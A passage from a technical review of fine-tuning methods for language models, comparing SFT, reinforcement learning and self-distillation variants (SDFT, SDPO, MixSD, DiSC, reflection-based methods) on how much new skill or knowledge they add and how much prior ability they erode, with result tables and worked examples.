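| SFT | 11.5 / 34.3 | 35.9 / 45.3 | 41.8 / 42.6 | 47.3 / 48.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.1 / 36.2 | 32.6 / 50.1 | 36.9 / 46.1 | 45.4 / 52.1 |
| Teacher: SFT copy | 10.3 / 35.0 | 28.3 / 47.1 | 35.7 / 43.3 | 44.3 / 47.2 |
| Teacher: reinforcement-learning copy | 20.0 / 36.6 | 32.3 / 49.6 | 37.7 / 45.5 | 45.5 / 52.1 |
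| Informed teacher | 12.6 / 35.1 | 25.5 / 49.4 | 27.9 / 45.5 | 28.3 / 51.3 |

Students taught by the SFT copies forgot more than students taught by the reinforcement-learning copies, although both groups trained with the same loss on text they generated during training. For Qwen3-8B, the students of the SFT copy lost 4.1 points on other abilities, while those of the reinforcement-learning copy gained 0.8. On-policy training passes on whatever the teacher has learned, including behaviors that hurt old abilities.

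A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Qwen3-8B had better general abilities than Qwen2.5-7B and was about as good at mathematics as a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning. But using Qwen3-8B as the teacher for Qwen2.5-7B lowered the student's mathematics score to 24.2% and its other scores to 47.1%, compared with 32.3% and 49.6% when the teacher was the reinforcement-learning copy.

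The informed teacher, the closest of these to SDFT, caused almost no forgetting because its students learned almost nothing from it. Three of the four students in the table got worse at mathematics. A model straight from pretraining may make poor use of a solution in its prompt, and the teacher here was frozen. The result doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose models already followed instructions, but it shows that reporting retention without also reporting how much the model learned can be misleading.

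SFT raised the three larger models' mathematics scores by two to five points more than reinforcement learning did, so part of its extra forgetting may come from learning more. The right comparison would be a gentler SFT run, stopped when its mathematics score matched that of reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues also looked at where the models' predictions had changed. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$ between each trained model and its starting point, on mathematics text and on text from the other tests, and took the ratio

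$$\rho=\frac{D_{\text{other}}}{D_{\text{maths}}}$$

A low $\rho$ means that training changed the model's behavior on mathematics far more than on other text. For Qwen3-8B, $\rho$ was 0.43 after SFT, 0.07 after reinforcement learning, 0.39 with the SFT copy as teacher and 0.07 with the reinforcement-learning copy as teacher. Forgetting tracked the change on other text more consistently than the change on mathematics, which fits the warning that a small shift on new prompts does not guarantee a small shift on old ones. The ratio can mislead on its own, because a model that barely changes can have a high $\rho$ and still forget little.

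### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Each method should have the same starting model, training prompts and information. Zuin and colleagues gave the informed teacher the same reference answer that SFT trained on, so neither method had more information than the other. An SDFT teacher that is given an article as well as an answer has an advantage that does not come from the algorithm.

Each method's learning rate should be chosen separately but by the same rule, because the losses differ and a rate that suits one method can ruin another. Each search should cover learning rates and batch sizes, over a range wide enough that the best setting isn't at the edge, and the rule has to take into account how well the model keeps its old abilities. The effort spent on the search matters too. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, SDFT had twice as many settings to try and needed nearly twice as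 much computation per run, so training for its search took about four times as much as SFT's.

Methods should be compared at the same level of new skill or, better, over the whole curve of what each gains and loses as its settings change. Tests of old abilities should include written answers, and safety should be scored separately. If safety is one part of a nine-part average, a method can look balanced while its resistance to jailbreaks falls by a third. Repeated runs are necessary when methods differ by one question out of 97.

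A comparison of methods trained on a sequence of tasks has to fix each method's settings before the later tasks are known, as in practice, and use the same tasks in the same order for every method. One such experiment could narrow the dispute over SDPO. It would use the four subjects from *Denser ≠ Better*, tune SDPO and GRPO separately for gain and retention on the first subject, and keep those settings for the other three.

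## What a model cannot teach itself

When a model writes its own training text, it can only produce text that is already likely under the model, given its prompt. For a task the model can nearly do, such as choosing the right software tool, a demonstration in the prompt is usually enough to produce a correct answer. The method works poorly when finding the answer takes trial and error, when the answer contains a fact the model would never generate, or when the model fails the task nearly every time.

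### Reasoning written with the answer in view

A model that has seen the solution to a problem explains it differently from one that is still working it out. Suppose a problem has two plausible methods and only one works. A model starts with the right one 60% of the time. When it starts with the wrong one, it notices and switches half the time, so it solves 80% of such problems. A copy that has seen the solution always starts with the right method and never switches. A model trained on the copy's text learns to stick with its first choice, but it still can't tell from the problem which method to choose. Its accuracy could fall to 60%, even though every target was correct.

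In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, 100 problems that it solved at most half the time. They then counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words per answer |
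|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An earlier answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then ran SFT on 800 correct answers from each of the two extremes, those written unaided and those written with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided answers changed little. Training on the others cut the model's score from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems. Those answers were also about a sixth as long, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from missing expressions of doubt or from missing steps.

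Another experiment comes closer to doing so. During GRPO training, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. The loss of expressed doubt therefore seems to explain part of the damage. But "check" often introduces a real verification, so the penalty probably also removed some useful work.

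Having the student write its own attempts did not solve the problem. A teacher prompted with the solution is unlikely to write "Hmm", and its predictions differed from the student's up to seven times as much on that word as on an average token. With full solutions in a frozen teacher's prompt, SDPO lowered the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, Qwen3-8B's by 12% and Qwen3-1.7B's by 46%. GRPO slightly improved the DeepSeek model. Lowering SDPO's learning rate tenfold only slowed the decline, so the decline is not explained by the poor settings behind much of the forgetting in other studies.

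One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read downwards, add up to 99. The SDPO model correctly derived that the top row's digits sum to 8 and that each column's digits sum to 9. It then left out the condition on the top row, counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000. It checked the example in the problem, but that example satisfies both conditions, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake. The GRPO model used both conditions and got the right answer, 45.

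In the original SDPO experiments, answers also became shorter, but accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The original chemistry data covers only six main types of question, and the coding experiments tested the model on its training problems. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on others. When they cut the training set to 128 problems or fewer, SDPO learned those problems quickly, with answers as little as an eighth as long. But on unseen competition problems, SDPO did the most harm when the training set was smallest. A developer who tests only on problems similar to the training set would not see this harm.

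Asking the teacher to express uncertainty helped only a little. The teacher used 31 doubt words per answer instead of 9, still far fewer than the 183 it used when it didn't know the solution. Showing it only the final write-up, without the reasoning, worked better, although the trained models still scored below their base models on AIME 2024. Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT improved Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions, possibly because the demonstrations there contained no reasoning.

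### One new fact, three targets

Suppose a company moves refunds for its Halden kettle to an office in Gdynia, a Polish port, and wants a model to know this. The handbook entry reads "Halden kettle refunds: Gdynia." Without the handbook, the model gives "Gdynia" a probability of 0.0001 at the point where the city belongs. It gives Gdańsk, a larger city nearby, 0.003. (For simplicity, each name is one token.)

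A faithful rewrite might be "Refunds for the Halden kettle go through the office in Gdynia." The sentence is now in the model's own style, but "Gdynia" is still improbable and adds 9.2 to the loss. No rewrite can avoid that increase without removing the fact. The model may still memorise the sentence but be unable to use the fact when a customer asks where to post a broken kettle. Training on several differently worded questions would help.

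A distorted rewrite replaces "Gdynia" with "Gdańsk" in the same sentence. "Gdańsk" adds only 5.8 to the loss, so a developer who selects targets by perplexity would prefer the wrong version. Training on it teaches the error in wording the model is already likely to produce, and scores on a benchmark of old abilities would look normal. A search for the exact word "Gdynia" would catch the mistake, but a filter that compares overall meaning could easily miss it.

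If the rewrite fails the check and training uses the original instead, the model learns the right city but also the handbook's clipped style. A few such entries probably do little harm, but with thousands of them the model may start to answer everything in that style. Dropping the entry avoids that risk, but then the model never learns where the refunds go.

### Mixing informed and uninformed text

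*MixSD* (2026) is designed to keep the fact in each target while making the rest as close as possible to what the base model would generate. Two copies of the base model generate each target together, one with the reference answer in its prompt and one without. Each token comes from the copy without the answer with probability $\lambda$ and from the copy with it with probability $1-\lambda$, and both copies continue from the same partial target. The model is then trained on these targets with ordinary SFT.

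If the uninformed copy writes the city, it will probably write the wrong one, so a program checks each target, allows up to ten retries and discards the example if they all fail. Longer names are harder to get right. If a name has three tokens and the uninformed copy can't guess any of them, an attempt succeeds 34% of the time with $\lambda=0.3$ and 3% of the time with $\lambda=0.7$.

The researchers tested the method on facts about invented people and places, and on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure questions about the real world. Each table cell gives the percentage of training facts recalled, then the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. "Informed copy only" means $\lambda=0$, which is close to target rewriting, and "Mixed" means $\lambda=0.5$.

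| Facts and model | Base model | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | Informed copy only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, Qwen3-1.7B | 0 / 56.5 | 99 / 14.3 | 99 / 5.1 | 96 / 8.6 | 97 / 40.3 |
| Invented, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0 / 82.6 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 89 / 77.5 |
| Invented, Qwen3-8B | 0 / 72.2 | 100 / 46.1 | 99 / 61.8 | 100 / 66.7 | 97 / 72.4 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.4 / 82.6 | 18.8 / 26.6 | 7.5 / 67.9 | – | 10.4 / 75.9 |
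| SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B | 2.5 / 72.2 | 16.8 / 30.4 | 8.3 / 61.7 | – | 9.3 / 70.0 |

On the invented facts, the informed copy alone prevented about four fifths of the forgetting in the two larger models. Mixing made a big difference only for the smallest model. For the 4B model, mixing preserved one more point of general ability but lowered recall by ten points.

The results on SimpleQA were less favourable. Mixing again preserved far more than SFT did, but the models learned less than half as much. Some facts may never have reached the training set. For the 4B model, the mixed targets lacked 28% of the distinct reference tokens to which the base model gave a probability below about 0.03%. Some of these will have been unusual but unnecessary wording, but others were probably names and dates.

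Much of the damage from SFT was a change in the form of the answers. After training on the invented facts, 96% of the smallest model's answers on AIME 2024 were short templates with little or no reasoning. When asked an arithmetic question, the model once answered "Ormavel Valley", one of the invented places. The baseline was also harsh, because the researchers chose each method's learning rate by its performance on the new data, ignoring what the model forgot, and trained on the invented facts for 20 passes.

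*MixSD* also tests mixing on facts that contradict what a model has already learned, and compares it with MEMIT, which calculates direct changes to selected weights instead of training on text. MEMIT lowered general scores by only one or two points but changed 53% to 70% of the facts. Mixing with $\lambda=0.3$ changed 97% to 99%, and the two larger models kept more than 90% of their general ability, but the smallest model's score fell from 56.5 to 17.6.

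### Learning from documents

Companies usually have documents, not neat pairs of questions and answers. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, propose a way to train on documents directly. Their method, DiSC, picks several sentences from a document. For each one, a frozen teacher reads the sentence after everything that precedes it, while the student reads the sentence alone. If $s_i$ is the chosen sentence, the loss is

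$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\|\,p_\theta(s_i)\big)$$

Suppose a notice announces that kettle refunds have moved to Gdynia and continues "Customers should now post their kettles to Gdynia." The teacher is given the announcement, so it assigns Gdynia a high probability at the end of the second sentence. The student is not given the announcement, and training raises the probability it assigns to Gdynia there. Neither model has to generate any text. The weakness is that the method relies on repetition. If a document mentions a fact only once, the teacher has few chances to pass it on.

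Padmanabhan and colleagues used 5,000 invented news passages that contradict the models' existing knowledge. They also tested a version of target rewriting in which the base model rephrases every document before training. The first two training columns below use the learning rate at which ordinary fine-tuning taught each model the most news. The last two use rates chosen to limit losses on instruction following, mathematics and coding to about five points each. Each cell gives accuracy on questions about the news, then the average score on those three skills.

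| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning, rate for learning | Rephrased, same rate | Fine-tuning, rate for retention | DiSC, rate for retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.5 / 69.7 | 40.9 / 53.3 | 42.9 / 54.5 | 36.3 / 67.9 | 44.2 / 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 / 58.8 | 35.1 / 48.1 | 37.4 / 45.0 | 33.9 / 57.6 | 44.9 / 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.4 / 60.3 | 44.6 / 48.1 | 38.1 / 50.9 | 38.5 / 59.1 | 42.3 / 59.7 |
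| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 / 83.1 | 35.4 / 73.9 | 32.2 / 63.7 | 32.6 / 82.0 | 37.4 / 81.1 |

Rephrasing the documents slightly reduced forgetting in two models and increased it in the other two, possibly because the rephrased documents were still news articles. Training a chat model to write articles may make it less likely to answer requests. The skills that declined most were mainly those that instruction training had originally improved, which supports this explanation.

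A lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting from ordinary fine-tuning. DiSC learned 4 to 11 points more news than ordinary fine-tuning under the same limit, but retained slightly less in three of the four models. None of the models learned the news well. The best result in the table is 44.9% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%.

### When correct attempts are rare

Filtering a model's own answers works only if some of them are right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

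$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

If a model has a $p=0.5$ chance of solving a problem, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solves 0.38% of the problems in Manufactoria, where it has to write programs in an unfamiliar language. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 3.7%. If all 742 training problems were equally hard, filtering out failed attempts would leave examples for about 28 of them. In practice, the remaining problems would mostly be the easiest ones.

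SDPO has a form of the same difficulty, because its teacher has only the error messages when every attempt fails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* that an error message often shows that something went wrong but not which decision caused it. In their method, the model makes one attempt, reads the feedback and writes a diagnosis of its mistake. It also adds general lessons to a shared "playbook" and removes those that prove misleading. The informed teacher receives all of this, plus any earlier solution to the same problem, and corrects the attempt token by token.

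In one Manufactoria problem, a program must accept any row of coloured symbols that contains the sequence BRBR. The model's first program referred to a state that didn't exist and passed no tests. The second rejected rows that started with another colour. The third fixed this but looped forever when the row ran out. The model recorded a lesson after each failure, and the fourth program passed every test.

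The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. Every method had one attempt per problem in each round of training, and the SDPO column shows the better of two versions.

| Task | Base model | SDPO | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria programs | 0.4 | 1.0 | 35.8 |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Simulating bouncing objects, harder (30B model) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
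| Labelling financial terms | 39.3 | 50.3 | 53.7 |

The model still failed more than 90% of the simulation problems, despite its impressive result on Manufactoria. Manufactoria may suit the method because a few rules about syntax and edge cases apply to nearly every program, but a simulation can fail because of a small numerical error that no general lesson would prevent.

Reflection improved the models faster at first than GRPO, which made eight attempts per problem. Reflection later became unstable, and on the easy simulation task its results declined after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest using reflection until the model succeeds fairly often and then switching to GRPO.

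The new information here comes from the program that runs the tests. In *ReTeach*, Tang, Li and Yu (2026) give the model less information, telling it only whether each attempt was right. The model reflects on its failures and tries again over several rounds. A successful retry is evidence that the reflection was useful, but if every retry fails, the results don't distinguish a confident wrong diagnosis from a good one.

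### When to use outside targets

A developer can quickly test whether self-written targets might work by putting the demonstration or document in the prompt, sampling some answers and checking whether the model now does the task. If it does, self-distillation is worth trying. If it doesn't, the model's own answers offer little to train on, and the developer needs text from people or a stronger model, or a reward that can guide the search for better answers.

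Outside text is also the better choice when the aim is to replace a firm habit. On tasks such as arithmetic in base nine, Zuin and colleagues got the largest gains from SFT on reference answers, though it caused some forgetting. The DeepSeek model that Kim and colleagues used also got its long reasoning from outside text, because DeepSeek had trained a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1. Training with a reward can also build such reasoning. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, GRPO raised its score on AMC 2023, an easier competition than AIME, by about 36 points, while SDPO raised it by 6.

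A dataset can also combine the two sources, for example by keeping the model's own answers where they are correct and using reference answers for the rest. For reasoning tasks, the model should write its answers without seeing the solution.

Facts that must be exact may be better supplied in the prompt than trained into the weights. Before any fine-tuning, the three Qwen models in *MixSD* answered 84% to 100% of the questions about invented facts when the prompt contained the right statement among about 50 others. SFT on those facts cut the smallest model's score on this test from 100% to 9%, so carelessly training a model on documents can also make it much worse at answering questions when those documents are in the prompt.
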